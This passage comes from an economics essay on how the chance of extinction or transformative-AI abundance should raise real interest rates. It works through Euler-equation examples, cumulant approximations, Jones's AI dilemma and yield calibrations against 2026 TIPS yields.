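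Chow and colleagues cite another Malawian study as evidence that people who expect to live longer save more. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) studied adults aged 45 and over, who typically put their own chance of surviving five years at around 50 percent when life tables implied more than 80. In randomly chosen villages, participants watched videos about why Malawians now live longer and saw survival statistics for people of their age and sex. A year later, they had invested more in tools, seeds, fertiliser and small livestock than participants in the other villages. But they had not changed their minds about their own survival, which makes the study weaker evidence for the claim.

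But the information changed what participants believed about other people's survival, not their own. The published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), reports that the information raised participants' estimate of a healthy person's chance of surviving five years by 4.3 percentage points, but their estimate of their own chance by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4. This version focuses on sexual behaviour and omits the results on saving and investment. In the 2020 version, the researchers guess that participants invested more because they expected other members of their household to live longer and benefit. If so, the experiment is evidence that people save for those who will outlive them, and extinction would remove that motive too.

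Some of the largest effects are on education. Chow and colleagues describe a study in which Emily Oster and colleagues examined people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were about 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney found that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3 percent.

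Education is an unusual investment because nobody can bequeath a degree. A carrier of the Huntington's gene who skips college might spend the money on travel or keep it for a younger sister, and only the travel would reduce saving. The disease also disables people years before it kills them, so a degree is worth less even to someone who doesn't care how long they live. In an American survey by Rawley Heimer and colleagues, which bears more directly on saving, people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk preferences, cognitive ability and social and economic background. But this is a correlation, and the survey had nothing like the arrival of a clinic to separate cause from effect.

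### Fear of nuclear war

A nuclear war would threaten heirs and other lenders as well as the saver, so Cold War behaviour comes closer to the case of extinction. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans thought the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even, and by 1989 the share had fallen to 29 percent. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed American telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. The link remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

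Comparisons across countries and over time also link fear of war to lower saving. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who considered a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, found that expectations of war reduced American saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues mistakenly describes the American correlations as positive, though their earlier post had the direction right.

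Slemrod's estimate is too large to take literally. If the same relationship held over time, the 23-point fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 would have raised the country's saving rate by about 9 points, and nothing like that happened. The sample has only nineteen countries, so a few that happened to be both fearful and thrifty, or neither, could change the result a lot. The survey evidence is less exposed to this problem, but fearful people may differ from others in ways its controls missed.

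Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction because many people might survive it. Their savings could be very valuable or worthless, depending on whether banks and governments survived too. Studies of share prices during the Cuban missile crisis have a related limitation. Chow and colleagues cite work by David Finer showing that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. This is evidence that investors feared the destruction of particular cities, whereas extinction would ruin every company.

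### From one household's saving to the interest rate

If many people save less at the current interest rate, the rate will tend to rise, but we can't tell from these studies how far. Baranov and Kohler estimate that the saving rate rises by 0.2 of a percentage point for each extra year of life expectancy. A 10 percent chance of extinction next year would reduce the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to live by about four years, so by this estimate their saving rate would fall by 0.8 of a point. To restore it, interest rates would have to rise by 8 points if each extra point of interest raised the saving rate by 0.1 of a point, but by only 1 point if each raised it by 0.8. The Malawian study measured how saving responds to life expectancy, but the rise in interest rates also depends on how saving responds to interest. Poor farmers in Malawi may also be a bad guide to how the people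 who own most of the world's bonds would behave.

As with faster growth, changes in investment can absorb some of the effect. Suppose again that the risk of extinction is 50 percent, with log utility, β = 1 and consumption of 100 in both years, but that people can now cut back on investment that would only have returned its cost. They then consume 133 this year, leaving 67 for next year if they survive. Survivors would consume half as much as people do today, so they would value an extra unit twice as much, which exactly offsets the 50 percent chance that no one survives. The interest rate stays at zero, and the fear of extinction reduces investment instead of raising the interest rate. If returns rose as investment fell, the rate would be between zero and 100 percent.

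Chow and colleagues searched for studies of how extinction risk affects real interest rates and found essentially none. Economists can compare interest rates with decades of growth forecasts, but nobody has a reliable record of how the probability of extinction has changed.

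## A chance of sudden abundance

A chance of sudden abundance has almost the same effect on the interest rate as a chance of extinction. In the case of abundance, people would still be alive to spend their savings, but they would already have so much that the savings would add little to their utility.

Take a single year with two possible outcomes. In the ordinary state, which has probability 1−p, consumption grows at its usual rate g. In the transformed state, which has probability p, consumption is X times what it is today. The Euler equation becomes

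u'(c0) = β(1+r)[(1−p)u'((1+g)c0) + p·u'(Xc0)].

With marginal utility of c^(−γ), today's consumption cancels out, leaving

1 + r = (1+ρ) / [(1−p)(1+g)^(−γ) + pX^(−γ)].

In their online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish assumed log utility, time preference of 1 percent and ordinary growth of 1.8 percent, which gives a rate of 2.8 percent if no transformation is possible. If there is a 10 percent chance of a transformation that would make consumption 30 percent higher than today, the sum in the brackets is 0.9/1.018 + 0.1/1.3, or 0.961. Dividing 1.01 by 0.961 gives 1.051, a rate of 5.1 percent. If consumption in the transformed state would be thirty times as high as today, the sum is 0.887 and the rate is 13.8 percent.

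| Consumption in the transformed state, compared with today | Required rate, γ = 1 | Required rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation possible | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 1.3 times | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| 2 times | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| 10 times | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| 30 times | 13.8% | 16.3% |
| Rising without limit | 14.2% | 16.3% |

With log utility, going from 1.3 to 2 times today's consumption adds three percentage points to the interest rate, while going from 10 to 30 times adds less than one.

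### The ceiling

To see why the rate levels off, let m be marginal utility in the transformed state as a fraction of marginal utility in the ordinary one. If r0 is again the rate without any chance of a transformation, the equation simplifies to

1 + r = (1+r0) / (1 − p(1−m)).

This is the extinction formula with p(1−m) in place of p. In the thirtyfold case, m is 0.034, so a 10 percent chance of abundance raises the rate as much as a 9.7 percent chance of extinction. With 30 percent more consumption, m is 0.78, so the same 10 percent chance raises the rate as much as a 2.2 percent chance of extinction.

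As consumption in the transformed state grows, m approaches zero and the rate approaches (1+r0)/(1−p) − 1, which is 14.2 percent in the example. The rate can't go higher, because an extra unit of consumption can't have negative value to people who are free to leave it unused.

The price of a bond shows the same thing. In the thirtyfold case, a bond that pays one unit next year costs 0.879 today, of which 0.875 is for the payment in the ordinary state and only 0.003 for the payment in the transformed one. Borrowers will have to repay their loans in the transformed state too, but repaying will be little burden to them then.

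*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) weights a jump in consumption in the same way, but it prices shares rather than bonds. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. It assumes γ = 4 and a technology that raises total consumption by half. If everyone shared the gain equally, an extra unit of consumption in the transformed state would be worth about a fifth of what it is worth today. So when utility is strongly curved, even a moderate boom brings the interest rate most of the way to the ceiling.

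With weak curvature, the required rate approaches its ceiling more slowly. Chow and colleagues compared changes in interest rates with changes in expected growth and found an average slope close to 0.5. If γ is 0.5, marginal utility in the thirtyfold state is still 18 percent of today's, and the required rate is 11.0 percent, against a ceiling of 13.2 percent.

The interest rate can approach its ceiling without infinite wealth. Some growth models predict that full automation would lead to infinite output in finite time, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls physically impossible. But with log utility, a thirtyfold increase in wealth is enough to bring the rate within half a percentage point of the ceiling. The rate would stay well below the ceiling if new goods kept marginal utility high. A commenter on the online post *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* partly accepted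 this objection, but still expected marginal utility to fall if growth accelerated.

### Probability matters more than size

Near the ceiling, the rate depends little on how rich the transformed state would be. Doubling consumption there from thirty to sixty times today's raises the rate from 13.8 to 14.0 percent, whereas doubling the probability from 10 to 20 percent instead raises it to 27.4 percent. So investors who don't know whether the technology would make people ten or a hundred times richer can still roughly agree on the price of a one-year bond if they agree on how likely the technology is to arrive.

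The ceiling also lets us infer a minimum probability from a rise in the rate. Suppose the one-year rate rose from 2.8 to 5.1 percent only because investors had begun to think a transformation possible. They would have to think it at least 2.2 percent likely, because at any lower probability even extinction would not raise the rate that much. But a 10 percent chance of consumption 30 percent above today's would explain the same rise. We therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether investors see a small chance of an enormous change or a larger chance of a modest one, or whether they have abundance or extinction in mind.

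This effect appears in Chow and colleagues' calculation of thirty-year rates, because growth of 30 percent a year compounds to enormous wealth within a few decades. When they raised the assumed probability that transformative AI would cause extinction if it arrived from 0 to 100 percent, the thirty-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

The ceiling is no longer a useful approximation, however, when the ordinary state is very unlikely. If the thirtyfold transformation is 99 percent likely, the required rate is about 2,260 percent, while the ceiling is over 10,000 percent. The ordinary state is then so unlikely that most of a bond's value comes from its payoff in the transformed state, even though an extra unit is worth little there. At the 10 percent chance of transformation in the example, the ordinary state accounts for 99.6 percent of the bond's value.

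These rates again assume that consumption cannot adjust. Suppose instead that people would otherwise consume 100 this year, but can consume more by cutting back on investments that return 2.8 percent. With a 10 percent chance of the thirtyfold state, they consume about 105 this year, and the interest rate stays at 2.8 percent. If the transformation does not come, they have about 97 next year instead of 102. The chance of abundance therefore leaves them poorer in nine cases out of ten, even though they made the best choice given what they knew.

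The example also has consumption jump within the year. *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multi-sector Endowment Economy* (Tsai and Wachter, 2014) instead models a boom as a rise in the growth rate of consumption, so people get richer only gradually after it begins. The rate on a very short loan doesn't depend on the probability of a boom, because the borrower has to repay before consumption has had time to rise. That rate rises only once the boom has started. A bond that matures years later can still lose value before a boom starts, since part of its life may fall within the boom.

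### The average future

Putting next year's average consumption into the formula for known growth overstates the interest rate. In the thirtyfold case, average consumption is 0.9 × 1.018 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.92 times today's. Multiplying by 1.01 gives an interest rate of 296 percent, about twenty times the correct one.

With log utility, 296 percent is the average return on a claim to everything the economy will produce next year, not the return on a safe bond. If output today is 100, this claim costs 99, because in each state the larger payoff exactly offsets the lower marginal utility. The claim returns 2.8 percent in the ordinary state and 2,930 percent in the transformed one, for an average of 296 percent. A safe bond returns 13.8 percent in both. The bondholder therefore does better than the owner of the whole economy nine times out of ten. The owner's high average return comes entirely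 from the transformed state, when extra money adds least to utility.

The shortcut becomes less accurate as the transformed state gets richer. If consumption in that state were 300 times today's instead of 30 times, the shortcut would give a rate of about 3,000 percent, while the true rate would rise only from 13.8 to 14.2 percent.

Average growth can still give the right interest rate if the states are weighted correctly. Chow and colleagues explain that under uncertainty the interest rate reflects expected growth after each state's probability is reweighted by marginal utility. In the thirtyfold case, this reduces the weight on the transformed state from 10 percent to just under 0.4 percent. Average growth with the new weights is 12.7 percent, and combining it with time preference of 1 percent gives 13.8 percent. This method is exact with log utility, but it saves no effort because finding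 the new weights requires calculating marginal utility in both states.

### The correction for variance

The standard formula for lognormal growth allows for uncertainty, but it fails here too:

r = ρ + γ × (mean log growth) − γ² × (variance of log growth)/2.

Log growth is the logarithm of the ratio of next year's consumption to today's. In the thirtyfold case, it is 0.018 in the ordinary state and 3.40 in the transformed one, with a mean of 0.356 and a variance of 1.03. With log utility, the formula gives −0.149 for the logarithm of 1+r, an interest rate of about −14 percent. The correct rate is about +14 percent, and the close match in size is a coincidence.

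The formula is exact when log growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A bell curve with this mean and variance implies a 36 percent chance that consumption will fall next year and a 15 percent chance that it will fall by more than half, but in the example consumption cannot fall. Variance counts deviations above and below the mean alike, so anyone who uses the formula here treats the chance of a windfall as if it came with an equal danger of ruin. People facing that danger would save heavily, so the formula gives a negative rate.

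The formula works well for smaller changes. If consumption in the transformed state is only 30 percent above today's, the formula and the exact equation both give an interest rate of 5.1 percent. The formula becomes unreliable as the peaks move apart. Once consumption in the transformed state exceeds about three times today's, the formula implies that further increases would lower the interest rate. At 300 times today's consumption, it gives a rate of −58 percent.

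### Adding further terms

One could hope to repair the formula by describing the distribution more fully. Martin (2013), in *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants*, shows what a complete version looks like. Cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third reflects skewness, or how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth reflects how often extreme outcomes occur compared with a bell curve. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. Writing the cumulants of log growth as κ1, κ2 and so on, and again using logarithms for the rates, the interest rate is

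r = ρ + γκ1 − γ²κ2/2 + γ³κ3/6 − γ⁴κ4/24 + …

The usual correction keeps only the first two cumulants. Martin tested how much this matters in a model of rare economic disasters, with γ = 4 and a time preference rate of 3 percent. The table shows his results beside those for the thirtyfold example.

| Cumulants included | Rate with a 10% chance of thirtyfold consumption | Rate in Martin's disaster model |
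|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 44.2% | 10.35% |
| Mean and variance | −13.8% | 7.11% |
| First three | 37.1% | 4.71% |
| First four | 9.4% | 3.04% |
| First five | 7.1% | 2.04% |
| All | 13.8% | 1.04% |

In Martin's model, each further term lowers the rate, so the approximations move steadily toward the exact value. A chance of disaster skews the distribution toward bad outcomes, which adds to the precautionary saving that variance already implies. A chance of abundance skews it toward good outcomes, so the third term raises the rate and more than offsets the second. With log utility, the approximations oscillate and converge very slowly, and even the first ten cumulants give only 11.4 percent. With γ = 2, they never converge, and adding terms eventually makes the answer worse.

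Martin avoids truncating the series by using a function that contains all the cumulants. For the interest rate, this means taking the logarithm of expected marginal utility, which leads back to the Euler equation. With only two possible states, expected marginal utility is the sum of two terms, so no approximation is needed.

### How good the transformed state is

The analysis so far has not depended on how good life would be in the transformed state. That matters a great deal for deciding how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, a question Jones (2023) analysed in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses when to stop using AI, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

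Using AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent for everyone who survives, but carries a 1 percent risk of losing all future utility. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, u(c)/(u'(c)c). For the United States today, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should continue using AI. It should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

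With log utility, the ratio reaches ten only after consumption has increased 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, the ratio reaches ten when consumption is 57 percent higher, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, for either value of γ, because the risk costs 12 percent of consumption from the beginning.

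Jones has to specify the level of utility because the choice is between living and not living. He sets utility after death at zero and adds a constant to the utility function that determines how much better life is than death. The constant does not affect marginal utility, so it drops out of the Euler equation, because a saver takes the probability of each state as given and only needs to know the value of one more unit of consumption in each. A society deciding whether to build a dangerous technology is choosing those probabilities, so it has to compare the level of utility in each state.

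In the thirtyfold example, the extinction risk people would accept depends on the level of today's utility, but the required interest rate does not. If we set today's utility at 6, as Jones does, a thirtyfold increase in consumption raises it to 9.4 with log utility but only to 6.97 with γ = 2. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, people would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 36 percent in the first case and 14 percent in the second to get that increase permanently. If today's utility were 100 instead of 6, with log utility and the same gain of 3.4, they would accept at most about 3 percent. The required interest rate with a 10 percent chance of the thirtyfold state would still be 13.8 percent. Two people could therefore agree on the price of a bond while disagreeing about whether anyone should build the technology.

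The gap is widest when consumption in the transformed state is infinite. In Jones's fuller model, where ordinary growth continues at 2 percent a year without AI, a society with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach that state. It would accept a risk of about 7 percent with γ = 2 and only 2.6 percent with γ = 3, because at these values utility has an upper limit and people today are already fairly close to it. The interest rate varies much less. With a 10 percent chance of infinite consumption, it is 14.2 percent for log utility, 16.3 percent for γ = 2 and 18.4 percent for γ = 3. These rates differ only because ordinary growth lowers marginal utility faster when γ is higher.

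Jones also considers that AI might make people live longer. If AI halved the death rate as well as raising growth to 10 percent, the acceptable extinction risk with γ = 2 would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent, because the utility gains from longer lives are not subject to the falling marginal utility of consumption.

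## A transformation whose date is unknown

People who expect a transformation rarely claim to know the year. They might give it a 2 percent chance this year and a higher chance in later years, and accept that it may never come. The yield on a thirty-year bond therefore depends on how likely the transformation is within those thirty years and how much richer people will be by then.

### From a probability to a yield

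For a bond that makes a single payment in year T, the Euler equation gives

(1+y)^T = u'(c0) / (β^T E[u'(cT)]),

where y is the yield. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the same condition as y = E[M]^(−1/T) − 1, where M is the stochastic discount factor over all T years. Events before year T affect the yield only through their effect on marginal utility in year T.

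Let S be the chance that the transformation has not come by year T, and suppose that money is worthless once it has. M is then zero with probability 1−S. Finance theory usually rules this out, because anyone could then get a claim on a possible payment for nothing. Andrews and Farboodi make an exception for human extinction and for an economy so rich that everyone can consume without limit. Expected marginal utility is S times what it would be if no transformation were possible, so

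(1+y)^T = (1+r0)^T / S,

where r0 is again the rate without any chance of a transformation. Taking logarithms and dividing by T, the yield rises by about −ln(S)/T.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that money becomes worthless within the year, and no such danger afterwards. S is then 0.9 at every maturity, and every bond loses 10 percent of its price. This raises the yield on a one-year bond by 10.5 percentage points. On longer bonds the same loss is spread over more years, so the ten-year yield rises by 1.05 points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.35.

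### The 2023 calibration

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues used the full equation to calculate how high real rates would be if investors believed the forecasts of AI researchers. They took the arrival dates from Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Chow and colleagues smoothed the updated forecast into a yearly chance of arrival of 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052.

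They gave the technology a 15 percent chance of causing extinction if it arrived, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed philanthropic foundation. If humanity survived, consumption would grow by 30 percent a year from then on. The interest rate without AI is again 2.8 percent, because the log utility, time preference and 1.8 percent ordinary growth are the same as in the thirtyfold example.

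Those inputs are now out of date, and they were fairly early even at the time. Chow and colleagues cite two surveys in which machine learning researchers gave median dates of around 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. In another survey, the median economist did not expect human-level machine intelligence until after 2070. Christensen and Rudebusch say the 2026 version of the paper still makes the same theoretical argument.

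The calculation starts with the chance that nothing has arrived by the end of 2052. There are seven years at 2 percent, seven at 3 percent and sixteen at 4 percent, so

S = 0.98^7 × 0.97^7 × 0.96^16 = 0.365.

If arrival always meant extinction, the thirty-year yield would rise by −ln(0.365)/30, or 3.4 percentage points. The exact formula gives 1.0282 × 0.365^(−1/30) = 1.063, which matches the 6.3 percent yield that Chow and colleagues report for this case.

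If arrival brings growth instead, the value of an extra unit of consumption thirty years from now also depends on the arrival date. If the technology arrived immediately, thirty years of growth at 30 percent a year would multiply consumption by about 2,600, and the extra unit would be worth almost nothing. If it arrived in the thirtieth year, people would be only 28 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, and the unit would be worth 78 percent of its ordinary value. The average over all possible arrival years in the period, weighted by their probabilities, is 10 percent of the ordinary value.

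Expected marginal utility, as a fraction of its ordinary value, is therefore 0.365 from futures in which no transformation has arrived, plus 0.635 × 0.85 × 0.10 from futures in which people are alive and growing rich. The total is 0.419, which gives a thirty-year rate of 1.0282 × 0.419^(−1/30) − 1, or 5.84 percent. Chow and colleagues report 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if no transformation is possible.

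### Why the outcome matters less for long bonds

If the transformation is certain to cause extinction when it arrives, the thirty-year rate is only half a percentage point higher than if it carries no risk of extinction. With the same inputs, the relative difference is much larger at short maturities.

| Maturity | Chance that AI has arrived | Rate if arrival always brings growth | Rate with a 15% chance of extinction on arrival | Rate if arrival always brings extinction |
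|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 10% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 21% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 20 years | 45% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 30 years | 63% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

In the first year, a 2 percent chance of extinction adds 2.1 points to the rate, while a 2 percent chance of rapid growth adds only 0.4, because a year of growth at 30 percent leaves people only moderately richer and they still value extra money. If the technology arrives before a five-year bond pays, extra money is worth on average half its ordinary value at that point. For a ten-year bond, it is worth about a third. For a thirty-year bond, it is worth so little that, for most arrival dates, rapid growth lowers the bond's value almost as much as extinction would.

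One could use the yield curve to tell whether investors expect growth or extinction only if one already knew when they expect the technology to arrive. Fear of extinction raises the one-year yield immediately, whereas the prospect of growth affects mainly longer maturities. But a curve that starts low and climbs could also come from investors who expect extinction some way off.

### Earlier and later dates

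Yields are far more sensitive to the arrival date. Chow and colleagues scaled the yearly probabilities up and down, keeping their 2:3:4 pattern, to match other forecasts for 2043. They also tried two much earlier timelines with a constant yearly probability. The last column shows −ln(S)/T, which assumes that money becomes worthless on arrival.

| Belief in 2023 | Chance of arrival within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate in their model | −ln(S)/30 |
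|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 points | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | 63% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 50% by 2032 | 87.5% | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98.4% | 13.0 | 13.9 |

The simple formula comes close in every row, although it leaves out what happens after the transformation arrives. It slightly overstates the rise because the transformation may arrive late, leaving people little time to get rich.

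Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never been above 5 percent, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within about ten years. They thought markets also rejected the baseline, since the thirty-year real yield was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. That second conclusion is less secure because their model already overstated real rates, giving 2.8 percent even without AI. The useful figure is the three percentage points that the baseline forecast adds. If investors had held the baseline beliefs at the end of 2022, the thirty-year real yield without those beliefs would have been about −1.3 percent. That is low, but the American thirty-year real yield had been below zero as recently as that March, and Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021. With the 2027 timeline, the yield without AI would have had to be about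 −10 percent.

Chow and colleagues also tested how the possibility of stagnation would change the result. They assumed a yearly chance that growth stops for good, adding up to 20 percent by 2053, which is more than they consider realistic. Under the baseline arrival dates, the thirty-year rate still rises by 2.1 points. If growth stopped at the start, people would be about 40 percent poorer after thirty years than under ordinary growth, and with log utility they would value an extra unit of consumption about 70 percent more. In most stagnant futures people would be better off than that, because the economy would grow for a while first. A 20 percent chance of stagnation therefore offsets only about a third of the effect of a 63 percent chance of transformation.

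### Soon or never

On all of these timelines, if the technology hasn't arrived by a given year, it may well arrive in the next. But someone might believe that the current approach to AI will either succeed within five years or fail permanently. Suppose they give each outcome a probability of one half.

S is then 0.5 at every maturity from five years up. If money is worthless after the transformation, every one of these bonds loses half its price, and −ln(0.5) = 0.69 has to be spread over the bond's life. The five-year yield rises by about 14 points, the ten-year yield by 7 and the thirty-year yield by 2.3. (With interest compounded annually, the rises are 15.3, 7.4 and 2.4 points.)

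A second person also sees a 50 percent chance of a transformation in the first five years, but thinks the yearly probability will stay at 12.9 percent until one arrives. This is the 2027 timeline from the 2023 post. The two people agree on the median date and the price of a five-year bond, but disagree widely on the prices of longer bonds. The table gives the rise in yields in points, using the logarithmic formula. "Growth or extinction" means a 15 percent chance of extinction on arrival and 30 percent growth otherwise.

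| Maturity | Soon or never, money worthless | Constant yearly chance, money worthless | Soon or never, growth or extinction | Constant yearly chance, growth or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.9 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 years | 6.9 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 30 years | 2.3 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

The last figure, 11.6, is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' 13.0 points. Annual compounding turns it into 12.7, and the remaining difference is rounding or timing. Most of the rise comes from years after the first five. The person with the constant yearly probability is almost certain that the technology will have arrived by 2052, while the person who believes in "soon or never" puts the chance at no more than 50 percent.

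A median date for the transformation is a poor guide to long-term yields. A forecast of even odds within five years, combined with a view of what would follow, implies what a five-year bond should yield but almost nothing about a thirty-year bond. The thirty-year yield also depends on what the forecaster would believe if five years passed without a transformation.

The "soon or never" belief also makes the yield curve slope steeply downward. If two people agree today on a loan that runs from year five to year ten, the lender gives up a payment in year five to receive one in year ten. The lender loses nothing if the transformation has made both payments worthless. Only the ordinary futures affect the loan's rate, so it is the ordinary interest rate. All of the premium is in the first five years, and a longer bond yields less because its yield averages the rates in those years with the ordinary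 rates in many later ones.

### Not knowing the yearly probability

The chance of arrival can also fall gradually, as people learn from each year that passes without the technology. Suppose they think it equally likely that the technology is impossible or that it has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year. Assume again that money is worthless after it arrives.

The probability of a transformation in the first year is 10 percent, which raises the one-year yield by 10.5 points. If people were sure that the probability was 10 percent every year, yields would rise by 10.5 points at all maturities. If they are unsure which of the two theories is right, the rise is 8.2 points at five years, 5.9 at ten and only 2.3 at thirty.

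Each year without an arrival is evidence against the first theory. After five such years, people would have lowered its probability from 50 percent to about 25, and the chance of arrival in the following year from 10 percent to about 5. The payment from a thirty-year bond will be worth something almost exclusively in futures where the technology was impossible all along, so people who buy the bond are mostly buying money for those futures.

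Martin Weitzman made this argument about interest rates themselves in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He asked how to value benefits in the distant future when the rate of return is unknown, and proposed averaging present values instead of rates. Suppose the rate for the next two hundred years is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. A unit received at the end is worth 0.137 today in the first case and 0.00006 in the second. The average is 0.068, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.35 percent, well below the 3 percent average of the two rates. As the horizon lengthens, the constant rate approaches 1 percent. In the same way, the lowest of the possible arrival probabilities determines how much the prospect of transformation adds to the longest yields. If the yearly chance under the sceptical theory were 1 percent instead of zero,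 the premium would approach one percentage point instead of falling to zero.

Weitzman's method was controversial among economists. Christian Gollier pointed out that the highest rate dominates if we average the future value of a unit invested today instead of the present value of a future unit. This ambiguity does not arise when we average over arrival dates, because the Euler equation specifies that we average marginal utility in year T. If money is worthless after the transformation, the arrival date affects that average only through S.

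Actual forecasts can have this shape too. Cotra's 2020 analysis gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2030, a median date of 2050, and a 20 percent chance of not arriving until after 2100. An investor in 2020 who accepted these probabilities and expected money to become worthless on arrival would have required about 1.1 percentage points of extra yield on a ten-year bond, 2.3 on a thirty-year bond, and 2.0 on an eighty-year bond, if one existed. The premium rises with maturity at first, as the yearly chance of arrival grows, then falls because the technology may be very hard to build.

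### When consumption changes

Forecasts of AI usually concern what machines will be able to do, but the Euler equation depends on when people's consumption changes. Companies need time to adopt a new technology and build the equipment to run it on, so consumption may change after the technology arrives. The 2023 calibration omits this delay by assuming that growth jumps to 30 percent in the year of arrival.

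Suppose everyone knows that a machine able to do any job will exist in three years. With log utility and a time preference of 1 percent, the ten-year yield is 22 percent if rapid growth begins as soon as the machine exists. If growth begins five years later, the yield is 8 percent. If it begins seven or more years later, investors' certainty about the machine has no effect on the yield, which is 2.8 percent, the same as if nobody expected the machine.

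Adding a ten-year delay to the 2023 calibration, while keeping extinction immediate, lowers the thirty-year rate from 5.8 to 4.6 percent. The ten-year rate falls from 4.4 to 3.1 percent, because only the risk of extinction is left to raise it. The delay has to be long compared with the life of the bond to make much difference. Chow and colleagues note that it doesn't matter whether growth accelerates gradually before advanced AI exists or suddenly afterwards, as long as consumption is high by the time the bond matures.

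Interest rates can also rise before consumption does. One reason is the demand for capital to build data centres. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another. In its model, wealth has strategic value, so households accept lower returns on productive capital to accumulate wealth, and interest rates can come under strong upward pressure well before any breakthrough.

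Forecasts of AI capabilities have kept changing. Andrews and Farboodi looked at how forecasts on the website Metaculus moved around the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. After some releases, the median forecast date for general AI, under one definition, moved later. Yet even these releases seem on average to have made forecasters more optimistic about AI progress on other questions, such as whether an AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040. The evidence is only suggestive, but investors who followed different forecasts would have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI was slowing down.

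Economists' growth forecasts are closer to the input the equation requires. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64 percent said AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6 percent a year over the next decade, though many commented that they expected a smaller increase. If about one percentage point of that growth came from population, consumption per person would grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. The Ramsey rule with log utility then gives a ten-year real rate of 4 to 6 percent. Ordinary economic optimism can therefore raise a ten-year yield as much as the 2023 calibration does, even if no one expects 30 percent growth or extinction.

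### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields are now considerably higher than when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The yield on ten-year TIPS rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.95 percent on December 3, 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). Thirty-year yields have also risen, from an average of 2.58 percent in December 2025 to 2.66 percent in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). In August, the Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at 2.973 percent, the highest yield for that term since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

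For any belief about AI, we can work out how low the ordinary rate would have to be for that belief to fit these yields. The table shows this rate for people who hold each belief at the end of 2026, using the ten-year yield from December and the thirty-year yield from the August auction. Every row assumes a 15 percent chance of extinction when the transformation arrives and 30 percent growth otherwise.

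| Belief about arrival | Ordinary rate implied by the 10-year yield | Ordinary rate implied by the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 yearly probabilities, with 4% a year continuing after 2052 | 1.0% | −0.2% |
| 50% within ten years, same yearly chance afterwards | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| 50% within five years, same yearly chance afterwards | −5.8% | −8.4% |
| 50% within five years, otherwise never | −2.9% | 0.6% |

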